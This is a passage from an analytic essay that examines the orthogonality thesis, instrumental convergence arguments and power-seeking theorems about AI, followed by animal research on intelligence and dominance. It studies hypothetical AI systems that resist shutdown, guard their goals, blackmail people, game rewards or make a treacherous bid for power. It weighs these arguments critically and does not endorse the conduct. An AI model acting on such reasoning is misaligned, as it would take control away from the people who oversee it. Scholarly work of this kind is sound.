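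People do change their goals, even ones they care about deeply. Dung suggests that humans' final goals may be basic drives that nobody revises, such as the drive to eat, but hunger strikers are evidence against this. A simpler explanation is that people have many goals and can judge each by the others. Someone who wants to be rich and to be a good parent may give up on wealth after deciding that pursuing it makes them a worse parent. A system with many goals could give up on paperclips in the same way, so Häggström's reply works best for a system whose only goal is to make paperclips.

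Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity is less convincing. A system needs only instrumental intelligence to work out that people could close its factory and how to stop them, so both premises can use "intelligence" in that sense. Müller and Cannon accept that AI of this kind could do great damage if people design or use it badly, and say they "could well be wrong somewhere".

### Moral truth as a source of goals

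A paperclip maximiser would have a reason to change its goal if some standard applied to it regardless of what it wanted. Moral realists think such a standard exists, because they hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths to theorems, which are the same whether a human or an AI proves them. The paper argues that if realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the right values even if its designers wanted it to have different ones.

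*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a more specific argument from the philosopher David Pearce. Pearce thinks that pleasure and pain reveal what is good and bad, so any advanced AI that could examine its own pleasure and pain would discover the moral truth. But a paperclip maximiser might feel neither, and a system that did feel pain might conclude only that its own pain was bad.

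According to Häggström, moral realism isn't enough to make a superintelligence moral. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must also be able to discover the moral truth, and knowing it must compel the agent to act on it. Häggström calls this combination a "tall order". Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate. If the answers were independent, about 27% would hold both views (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, which would make the share smaller. The hope that realism would make a superintelligence moral therefore depends on a combination of views that probably only a minority of specialists hold, though their share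 is not the probability that the views are true.

Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could hold even if moral truths motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a system might be superb at planning but lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues instead that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of the range of combinations of intelligence and goals that Bostrom's thesis allows. Who is right depends on whether a system can be superintelligent without fully understanding moral truths. This seems possible, though it is odd to imagine a machine that can out-argue every moral philosopher but doesn't understand the moral claims being argued about.

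A superintelligence that followed the moral truth might not be safe for people either. Suppose the truth is hedonistic utilitarianism, which says to maximise pleasure and minimise suffering. Häggström recounts Bostrom's suggestion that a superintelligence would then have strong reasons to turn all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement that produces the most pleasure. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so the conversion would kill everyone. Bostrom's proposed compromise is to keep the Milky Way for humans and convert the other galaxies.

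### Understanding a reason and being moved by it

Some people seem to know that an act is wrong and not care. Philosophers call them amoralists, and psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists say that such people don't sincerely judge the act to be wrong, and may mean only that other people call it "wrong". Dung points out that this offers little comfort, because if a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that it didn't make a genuine moral judgement.

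Even a machine that makes genuine moral judgements might not act on them. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement brings "at least a minimal motivation" to act on it. Other motivations can outweigh a minimal one, and people who think it is wrong to eat meat sometimes eat it anyway. A paperclip maximiser might likewise be slightly reluctant to kill people but still do it. Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

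Understanding a moral reason, then, doesn't guarantee being moved by it, but it could make it more likely. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects that anyone who accepts the thesis in practice can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. According to Dung, Aaronson has also pointed out that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many scientists who fled Germany were Jewish and had little choice. Armstrong lists highly intelligent people who acted immorally, including the physicist Philipp Lenard, who was a Nazi, and the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who became the Unabomber.

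Neither list is strong evidence, because nearly all humans start with some concern for others, and education may work by showing them what that concern requires. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, offers a better reason to expect a link. He suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, so a system that became good at one would normally become good at both. If so, a superintelligence is unlikely to be ignorant of morality, but this is a weaker reason to rule out one that understands morality and ignores it.

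### Whether intelligence needs values

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), Francis Heylighen rejects the separation between intelligence and goals, arguing that an agent without values could not think effectively. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games. Nobody could examine them all, and real life offers far more options than chess. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore nearly everything and concentrate on what is relevant, a difficulty that AI researchers call the frame problem. Animals do this with values that evolution gave them, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which often signal poison. Language models do it by learning which words plausibly come next in human writing, and Heylighen thinks they pick up human values the same way.

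Heylighen tests this on a hypothetical language model asked to design a system that maximises paperclips. He says that even if the model were capable enough to find a way to turn living tissue into paperclips, it would never propose using people as raw material, because that idea is so alien to everything it has learned that the probability is zero.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, tried something similar on a real model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, because the aim was to save lives and end suffering. Thorstad concludes that advanced systems need not take badly worded goals as literally as in the paperclip story. This is a good reason to doubt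 that a language model would kill people because it had misunderstood an order for paperclips. But the test only shows how GPT-4o answers the question, and a system that didn't care about people could give the same answer.

Heylighen's more general argument shows that an agent needs some way to judge what is relevant, but the values it uses to do so need not be humane. Chess programs cope with the 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games by learning which positions are promising, and their only goal is checkmate. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could be excellent at judging what matters for making paperclips.

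Heylighen also concedes that a model trying to save a user's job might look for compromising information about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He expects developers to prevent this by training models to refuse. But this model has learned from human writing and still chooses a harmful means to an innocent goal, as the paperclip maximiser does on a larger scale.

Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it reward. Dung notes that this can make a system very good at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Some systems that play video games have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. At least within games, a system's skill and its goal seem to vary independently.

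As Dung says, it is an open question whether this holds for broader abilities. Perhaps only some rewards can teach a system to handle the full range of real-world tasks. If so, great competence would rule out some goals. Today's language models probably start out much closer to human values than a paperclip maximiser. How close they stay depends on which behaviour training rewards.

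## Why agents with different goals might all seek power

An AI system has to pursue its goal, whatever it is, in a world where people can switch it off, retrain it or use the resources it needs. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, survival and resources help with most final goals. If that is right, a system could have reasons to take power from people even if it has no drive to dominate them.

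### The chess robot

In *The basic AI drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm unless people design them carefully. He told a conference audience that even a chess robot could be dangerous, as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) recounts. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stop people from turning it off, because it can't play while it is off.

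The robot would also resist anyone who tried to make it care about draughts as well as chess, because it would then play less chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) allows for exceptions. For example, a very poor system might let a marketer pay to change its goals if it would otherwise have to shut down.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests that the agent feels an urge, whereas a chess robot might feel nothing about its off switch.

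Bostrom lists five convergent instrumental goals: survival, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources. For software, he thinks keeping the final goal matters more than survival. If a program's goal is to calculate digits of pi, deleting it does little to set back that goal as long as an exact copy carries on, but changing the program's goal would be a serious setback. Resources are useful because, with good enough technology, matter and energy can serve almost any purpose.

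Even a modest goal might lead an agent to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can count them again, and then build better equipment to check the count, since there is always a small chance of a mistake. So a goal of the form "make *n* and then stop" isn't necessarily harmless. But Bostrom adds that the agent would keep checking only if this didn't conflict with anything else it cared about. If it also cared even slightly about leaving other people's property alone, it would soon stop.

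Bostrom attaches other conditions. An agent without advanced technology, or one with rivals as strong as itself, may find that expansion isn't worth the resources it takes. An agent may also change its own goals to win the trust of others, since partners might refuse to deal with one that wasn't committed to keeping its promises.

Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it has, because it no longer has the old one. They may be right about what counts as irrational, but a chess robot that compares possible futures before it acts will still expect less chess in futures where it stops caring about chess, and that is enough to predict that it will resist the change.

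### The coffee robot

LeCun and Zador's article led to a 2019 argument on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined that a human might switch off the coffee-fetching robot, and that the robot had a button that would switch off the human. He said the robot would necessarily press the button, even though it had no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and called this "a simple mathematical observation".

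The mathematics is indeed simple. Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, that the human will switch it off with probability *q* before the coffee arrives, and that the robot counts harm to the human as a cost *c*. Pressing the button gains the robot *q* and costs it *c*, so it presses whenever

*q* > *c*.

Russell's robot cares only about coffee, so *c* is zero and even a one-in-a-million chance of interruption is enough.

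LeCun accepted the logic but thought it relevant only to "a fantasy world" in which people were clever enough to build superintelligent machines but foolish enough to give them goals without safeguards. In the terms above, designers would make *c* large. Cars without brakes would kill people, he said, but nobody is stupid enough to leave out the brakes. He had four other replies:

- The robot has no more reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee.
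- People can add new terms to its objective if it behaves badly.
- It would still be physically vulnerable, just as a virus can kill a person who is far more intelligent than it is.
- A machine built solely to stop it would win, given similar computing resources.

The reply about delivering the coffee works only for tasks that end. Another participant, Elliot Olds, gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, a task it would never finish. People can add new terms only if the machine lets them, and the chess robot wouldn't. Russell found the idea of machines built to fight other machines "terrifying", and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, took him to mean that the defenders could be misaligned too.

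The participants also disagreed about what to learn from Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun said the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, after seeing the side effects. Russell took this as proof that competent people do give powerful systems the wrong objective, while LeCun thought it showed that they notice and fix the mistake. Both were right, but Facebook's software did nothing to stop its engineers from changing it, so the case is weak evidence about a system that would try to stop them.

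Zador asked why killing people would be the robot's best plan. He argued that people might retaliate, which would put the coffee at risk, and that a robot strong enough not to worry about retaliation could put a force field around its off switch instead. Russell answered that we should also avoid a robot nobody can switch off. This is a good answer if the worry is loss of control, but it leaves Zador's objection to the prediction of extinction largely unanswered.

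LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. He asked why else orangutans, which aren't social animals, don't try to dominate others. Whatever the explanation for orangutans, an instrumental goal in a system that plans by calculation is exactly as strong as its contribution to the final goal. The coffee robot's reason to press the button is very weak if *q* is 0.001 and very strong if *q* is 0.9.

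Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people can solve the problem of misaligned values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving it, while Russell was not, given what was at stake. Russell's example shows that a machine can have a reason to disable a person even if nobody built in a wish to harm or dominate, but it doesn't help to estimate the chance of solving the problem.

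### What Turner and colleagues proved

Russell chose the coffee robot's goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked instead what would be best for most goals an agent could have. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. The list of rewards represents the agent's goal. An optimal agent collects as much reward as possible over time, and a discount rate *γ* between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

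They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*)/*γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and E is the average over goals. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for already being in *s*, because the agent cannot control it. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1.

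Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. If the agent can settle in whichever of two states it prefers, its power is 2/3, because the better of two draws is higher on average. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4. Power in this sense means having good options, and it need not involve power over anyone else.

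To make claims about "most" goals, Turner and colleagues shuffle a list of rewards so that the same rewards are assigned to different states. Suppose one action leads to options that match all those a second action leads to, plus other useful ones. They prove that, under certain conditions on the environment, more of the shuffled lists favour the first action than the second. This holds for any list of rewards, so the result can be applied without guessing the agent's goal.

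Shutdown does badly by this measure because the agent can never leave that state. The paper's example is the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single final screen, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of other situations. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore make it best to avoid the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

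The result about shutdown applies to agents that care about their average reward over an unlimited future. In one of the paper's small examples, an agent that cares only about the next state is equally likely to prefer the path with more options and the path with fewer. The proof also doesn't depend on anything special about death, so the same reasoning shows that a robot will usually not want to stay forever in the exact centre of a particular room.

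An action that leads to less power can be better for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The action that leads to more power is best for only a third of randomly chosen goals, because for the others it is a detour.

### A count with four outcomes

A small example shows where the result comes from. A machine can shut down, which leads to outcome A, or stay on, which lets it choose between outcomes B, C and D. If we assign the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the outcomes at random, there are 24 possible assignments. A gets the highest value in six of them and B, C or D gets it in the other 18, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If staying on lets the machine choose between *n* outcomes instead of three, it is best in *n*/(*n* + 1) of cases, which is 90% for nine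 outcomes and 99% for 99.

This count assumes that the machine always identifies the best outcome and can bring it about with certainty. It also assumes that the machine gives up nothing by staying on, that nobody tries to stop it, and that it cares only about which outcome it reaches, not how it gets there.

The conclusion depends most on the assumption that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the machine's favourite. If developers trained machines to accept shutdown so well that A was the favourite nine times out of ten, staying on would be best in only one case out of ten, no matter how many other outcomes there were. But if they trained a machine only to do jobs that it can't do while it is off, A would hardly ever be its favourite, and staying on would be best in nearly every case.

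The count also doesn't show what the machine would do to avoid being shut down. Outcome B might be finishing someone's accounts, after which the machine would have no objection to shutting down.

Turner and colleagues don't claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They point out that real agents can't see everything around them, that trained systems are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good rewards rather than random ones. They do conjecture that optimal agents who care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. But the question that matters most to the extinction argument is when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, and they say they don't yet understand this.

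### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad thinks that discussions of instrumental convergence run three claims together:

- **Goal realisation:** some things, such as money or power, would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

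Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So goal realisation can be true of an agent that pursues money only in moderation, and only the catastrophic version supports the argument for extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power won't necessarily obliterate every rival, since it may care at least a little about its rivals' people.

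These other concerns are part of *c* in the coffee robot's inequality. Goal realisation implies only that *q* is above zero. To conclude that catastrophe will follow, someone must also argue that *c* is very small or that the gain from power is enormous.

Thorstad also argues that a proof about avoiding shutdown would help show that an AI already trying to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, but wouldn't explain why it would try to disempower humanity in the first place. This seems too quick, because the coffee robot starts out with no interest in the human and gets a reason to disable them only because they might switch it off. Thorstad allows that the argument would work if an AI thought it had to disempower all of humanity to avoid shutdown. He is right that Turner and colleagues don't show this.

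### Dreamland and shuffled goals

Thorstad next objects that anyone can reverse the count by adding harmless options. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave.

If we replace outcome A in the four-outcome case with twelve different dreams and keep B, C and D, there are 15 outcomes. Staying in the real world was best for 75% of goals, but it is now best for only 20%, because the highest value falls on B, C or D in 3 of 15 cases. If this reasoning shows that most agents will avoid shutdown, it also shows that most agents will choose to dream for ever.

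If this prediction is right, engineers can easily solve the problem by building a Dreamland. If it is wrong, presumably that is because a clever agent would see that the dreams are much alike and treat them as a single outcome. But then the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do, so it proves little that shutdown is only one state. Thorstad finds this second answer more plausible.

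The objection refutes any argument that infers a probability directly from the number of states, but it doesn't show that the chess robot is any safer. A robot that wants to play chess in the real world has no use for dreams, however many there are, because none of them contains real chess. To predict what the robot will do, we need to know which differences between outcomes matter to its goal.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most ways of shuffling his values favour a crime, yet he is no more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI that values shutdown most will shut down,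 even if most shuffled versions of its values would keep it running.

This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast, because training doesn't give agents random values. Thorstad mentions an agent that, like the labyrinth robot, learned a goal close to the intended one. It was trained to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect the keys for their own sake.

But an agent has to be running to collect keys, just as it does to open chests. Companies build AI systems to get work done, so the goals they intend, and most of the slightly different goals a system is likely to learn instead, give it some reason to stay on. This follows from Omohundro's argument without any shuffling. Neither argument settles how much weight a system trained on human writing and feedback would give to the people in its way.

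### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that the desires of a superintelligence, called Sia, are random, and asks what we could then predict. Each way the world could go has a number representing how much Sia would like it, and learning one number gives us no information about the others.

In a one-off choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the actions are. So if the choice is whether to acquire resources, and no further choices follow, random desires give us no reason to expect Sia to acquire them. With three actions available, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one.

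Gallow does find that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, actions that keep its desires as they are, and actions that allow more choices later. To see why Sia would tend to keep its desires, suppose it will later choose between *a* and *b*, and changing its desires now would make it choose *a*. If it keeps them, it can choose whichever it likes better. It is therefore comparing the higher of two random numbers with a single random number. If all three come from the same distribution, the single number is highest a third of the time, so Sia keeps its desires in two cases out of three.

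The bias towards more choices works like the count with four outcomes, but it isn't a bias towards survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option straight away. Most plans start by pulling the trigger, because that can lead to more choices, so an agent that chose its plan at random would probably risk its life.

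It isn't clear what any of these biases would mean for people. Killing everyone would remove a threat to Sia's desires, but other agents also create choices, so a world without them might offer fewer choices. People's responses to an attack are hard to predict, so attacking them might leave more to chance than not attacking. An action can also be unlikely even if Sia is biased toward it. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

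Gallow also allows Sia to care about how it gets what it wants. An agent that loves calculating digits of pi might not want to stop calculating to turn people into computers, even if this would let it calculate more digits later. The count with four outcomes rules this out by assumption. But Gallow's results depend just as heavily on desires being random, and Gallow says that finding out how dangerous superintelligence is will take empirical work on what AI systems actually want.

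### When power is worth seeking

Tarsney agrees with Gallow and Thorstad that earlier arguments fell short, but tries to state precisely what is right about them. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery that the other does and at least one more.

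Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more power in this sense. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. The proof assumes that the agent maximises expected value and isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Survival usually counts as more power, because a dead agent has only one lottery available, and a living agent can normally get much the same one by doing nothing.

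The proofs imply that an agent may take some risk to gain power, not just accept it when doing so requires no sacrifice. Tarsney admits that the proofs are elementary, though, and the result may seem true by definition. A more serious limitation is that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, so one position rarely offers everything that another does.

Where neither position includes the other, there may be no answer to which gives more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely, or raise the probability of any one to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please thinks three outcomes are perfect (worth 1) and one is terrible (worth 0). An agent that is hard to please thinks one is perfect and three are terrible.

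| Agent | Expected value of ruling out one outcome | Expected value of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please wants protection against its one bad outcome, and the other wants a better chance at its one good outcome. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every possible position by power can predict what random agents will choose. In cases like this one, we need to know something about the agent's goals to predict its choice.

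Instrumental convergence predicts more when an agent could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could choose any outcome or any gamble over outcomes, so no agent that maximises expected value could do better with anything else. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, and Tarsney says it would tempt most such agents unless they already expected to do very well without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it.

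These exceptions can be put into a formula like the coffee robot's. Let *u* be how well the agent expects to do if it leaves power alone, on a scale where 1 is the best outcome and 0 is the worst. Let *s* be the probability that a bid for near-absolute power would succeed, and suppose that success is worth 1 and failure 0. If the agent counts the harm done by the bid as a cost *c*, it has a reason to try when

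*s* − *c* > *u*.

An agent that expects to get 90% of what it wants by cooperating with people would need a better than 90% chance of success to gain from trying to seize power, even if it doesn't care about harming them. An agent that expects to get only 1% by cooperating might try with a 2% chance.

Intelligence affects this inequality mainly through *s*. A system can become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, even if its goals stay the same, because a bid for power that would once have failed might now succeed. This could lead to a treacherous turn. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence that wants only to calculate digits of pi cooperates with people until it expects to calculate more digits by destroying humanity.

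If there were many agents of similar strength, *s* would be low for each of them. Tarsney says that in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope for anything like absolute power, the convergence argument may be of little use for predicting what AI agents will do.

One agent can also have power without taking it from another. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that whoever speaks up first gets the toppings they want. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, so the argument still depends on a conflict between what an AI wants and what people want.

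### What this means for "must", "probably" and "might"

Instrumental convergence can't show that a superintelligence must threaten people. An agent that wants to shut down has no reason to fight for survival, and one that cares enough about people has a reason not to take power from them, however intelligent it is.

The theorems alone don't establish that a superintelligence would probably seize power. That conclusion also requires arguing that it would have a good chance of success, that it would get much less of what it wanted by cooperating, and that it would care too little about the people it disempowered. If its goals were random, the last two might be likely, since few such goals would concern human welfare. But developers don't choose goals at random, and neither Turner and colleagues nor Tarsney tries to show that training fails often enough to produce agents like this.

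The claim that a superintelligence might threaten people requires only one capable system with an open-ended goal, too little concern for people and a high enough chance of success. The goal doesn't have to be random. Tarsney remarks that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would tend to seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". Nobody has derived that probability, or any other, from the theorems. LeCun's best reply is that competent developers would never build such a system.

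## Intelligence and dominance among animal species

The theorems leave open whether more intelligent agents really do end up in control. For evidence that they do, people often point to gorillas, whose survival now depends on what humans do with their forests. AI Impacts sets out the second species argument in three steps:

1. Humans dominate other animals, and can drive them extinct, mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
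2. So if another "species" appears with cognitive abilities superior to ours, humans will lose control of the future, which will then lose most of its value.
3. AI will become that species.

Russell's "gorilla problem" is the open question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. AI Impacts also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who shortens the argument to "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans" and admits that it is "very far from airtight logic". The researcher Richard Ngo says that humanity might become only the second most powerful species if AIs don't want to obey. This condition makes the argument more plausible, but the argument then depends on what AIs want as well as on their intelligence.

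Step one is only about humans, so it supports step two only if humans are an example of a general rule that intelligence brings dominance. If there is such a rule, there should be evidence of it in other animals. For example, more intelligent individuals might rank higher in their groups, and more intelligent species might survive and spread better, or control the less intelligent species around them.

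### Rank within a group

*Group social rank is associated with performance on a spatial learning task* (Langley, van Horik and colleagues, 2018) reports that dominant male pheasants were better at learning which of two tunnels led out of an arena. The researchers kept 18 wild-caught males in a pen with 16 females and tested 15 of the males. They later watched 367 hostile encounters between the males and rated each male's dominance from the results, using a version of the Elo system. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with 2.78 times the odds of choosing the right tunnel. If a male with an average rating chose correctly 70% of the time, a male rated one standard deviation higher would do so about 87% of the time.

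In other animals, dominance is mostly not linked to intelligence. Guadagno and Triki (2024), in *Executive functions and brain morphology*, tested whether up to 43 African cichlid fish could adapt when a rule changed, resist swimming straight at food behind clear plastic, and remember where an object had gone. Dominant fish did no better than subordinate ones. *Cognitive flexibility and sociality in Guinea baboons (Papio papio)* also found no link with rank, though 18 baboons may have been too few to reveal one. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Social Dominance Status* lists eight cognitive comparisons in laboratory mice. Five found no difference between dominant and subordinate mice, and the other three gave conflicting results about which did better.

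Results can conflict even within one species. Langley and colleagues cite older experiments in which subordinate long-tailed macaques made fewer mistakes than dominant ones. But *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* reports that rank made no difference when long-tailed macaques took a broad set of tests, and that it also made no difference for olive baboons or two kinds of lemur.

Some tests may measure access to the equipment as much as ability. In *Influences of demographic, seasonal, and social factors on automated touchscreen computer use*, low-ranking rhesus monkeys tended to take longer to finish their training. They may have learned more slowly, or other monkeys may have kept them away from the screens.

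Even where cleverness and rank go together, either could cause the other. A pheasant that quickly learns its way around may be better at holding a territory. But high rank can also bring better food and more chances to practise. Low rank might even make an animal cleverer. *Exploring individual variation in associative learning abilities through an operant conditioning task* mentions subordinate baboons that run ahead to reach food before the dominant animal arrives.

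In *The relationship between social rank and spatial learning in pheasants, Phasianus colchicus* (2018), researchers tested pheasant chicks, released them, and caught some of them again as adults. Among the eight birds with both a chick score and an adult rank, accuracy as a chick did not correlate with later rank. Chicks that needed fewer trials to learn tended to rank higher as adults, with a correlation of about 0.5, but with eight birds that could easily be chance.

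Social life also seemed to affect learning. The researchers randomly housed males with two or four females, and the males with four later chose correctly more often. In earlier work that Langley and colleagues describe, the mouse that became subordinate in a pair got worse at spatial learning. Macaques that fell in rank made fewer errors, perhaps because high rank had been stressful.

Oldham, Agha and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive and non-cognitive factors predict pigs' positions in an aggression social network*, had a much larger sample and tested the animals before rank could affect the results. They gave pigs learning tests and then mixed 175 of them into new groups, where strangers fight to settle who is dominant. In the harder test, the reward moved to the side that had previously been wrong, and 51 of 102 pigs adapted well enough to pass. Pigs that passed beat about 39% of their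 possible opponents, compared with 31% for pigs that failed, but they also lost to more, 39% compared with 33%. Neither difference quite reached statistical significance. The better learners seem to have had more fights with a clear result, but this doesn't show that they were more likely to win a given fight.

In some species, rank depends largely on factors other than intelligence. Among cichlids, bigger fish outrank smaller ones. Female macaques inherit their rank from their mothers, and a male's rank depends largely on how long he has been in the group, according to *Evolutionary and biomedical implications of sex differences in the primate brain transcriptome*. Alliances can upset this order. *Shedding light on social dominance within the affective neuroscience personality scales* describes middle-ranking rhesus males who banded together and ousted the alpha male. That may well have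 taken social skill, which an ordinary learning test wouldn't detect.

In *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025) compared the social skills of 60 rhesus macaques, which have steep hierarchies and fight hard, with those of 40 Barbary macaques, which are closely related but more easygoing. Both species did about equally well at following a person's gaze and working out what a person knew or wanted. If anything, the less domineering species did slightly better, since individual Barbary macaques were more likely to do well across all the tasks.

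### Elephants, orangutans and testosterone

These results are partly what LeCun and Zador would expect. In Scientific American, they suggest that if we had evolved from elephants or orangutans, we might associate intelligence with cooperation instead of dominance. They also say that intelligence was key to social dominance among our primate ancestors, but the studies of living monkeys give little support even to that claim.

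*Does greater intelligence imply threatening intentions?* is right that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance. *Strategies of protected area use by Asian elephants* reports that females' groups keep splitting and merging, which makes a hierarchy hard to enforce. Males compete for mates, and *Males have more aggressive and less sociable personalities than females* found the difference its title describes. This comparison is better evidence than most because males and females belong to the same species. Unless one sex is much cleverer than the other, intelligence can't explain why they behave so differently.

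LeCun also cited orangutans in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, but they are a weaker example because the article he was promoting says that males occasionally fight over females.

LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. Male elephants fit this conclusion. *Social Behavior and Group Formation in Male Asian Elephants (Elephas maximus)* explains that they periodically enter a breeding state called musth, which starts with a surge of androgens, the group of hormones that includes testosterone. But testosterone can't be the whole explanation, because female macaques have stable hierarchies of their own. *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups* finds that female primates' hierarchies are organized much like those of males.

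LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence doesn't make an animal want rank. But this doesn't resolve the gorilla problem, because humans threaten gorillas by clearing forests for other purposes, not by trying to outrank them.

### Brain size, extinction and invasion

Researchers who compare species usually measure brains, because extinct animals can't be given learning tests. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, using the space inside the skull to estimate brain size.

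The surviving species had larger brains than extinct species of similar body size, but the size of the gap depends on how the comparison accounts for relatedness between species. In a simple comparison, the survivors' brains were 83% larger. The gap falls to 53% when the analysis allows for differences between broad groups such as carnivores and primates, and to 14% when it uses the full family tree. Much of the 83% therefore reflects the loss of whole groups with small brains, such as the giant ground sloths. Many of these animals lived in South America or Australia, which lost more large mammals than other continents.

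Body size mattered more than brain size. A model using body mass and the species' family tree accounted for 81% of the variation in which species survived. Adding brain size raised this to only 84%, though the improvement was statistically significant.

Species that people carry to new places provide another test, since newcomers have to deal with unfamiliar food and predators. Amiel, Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Smart Moves*, studied 561 introductions involving 72 species of amphibians and reptiles. Species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves in six of seven regions. In three of those six, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect, and two of those three had only one or two recorded failures. In Australasia, species with smaller brains did better, possibly because food is scarce there and brains use a lot of energy.

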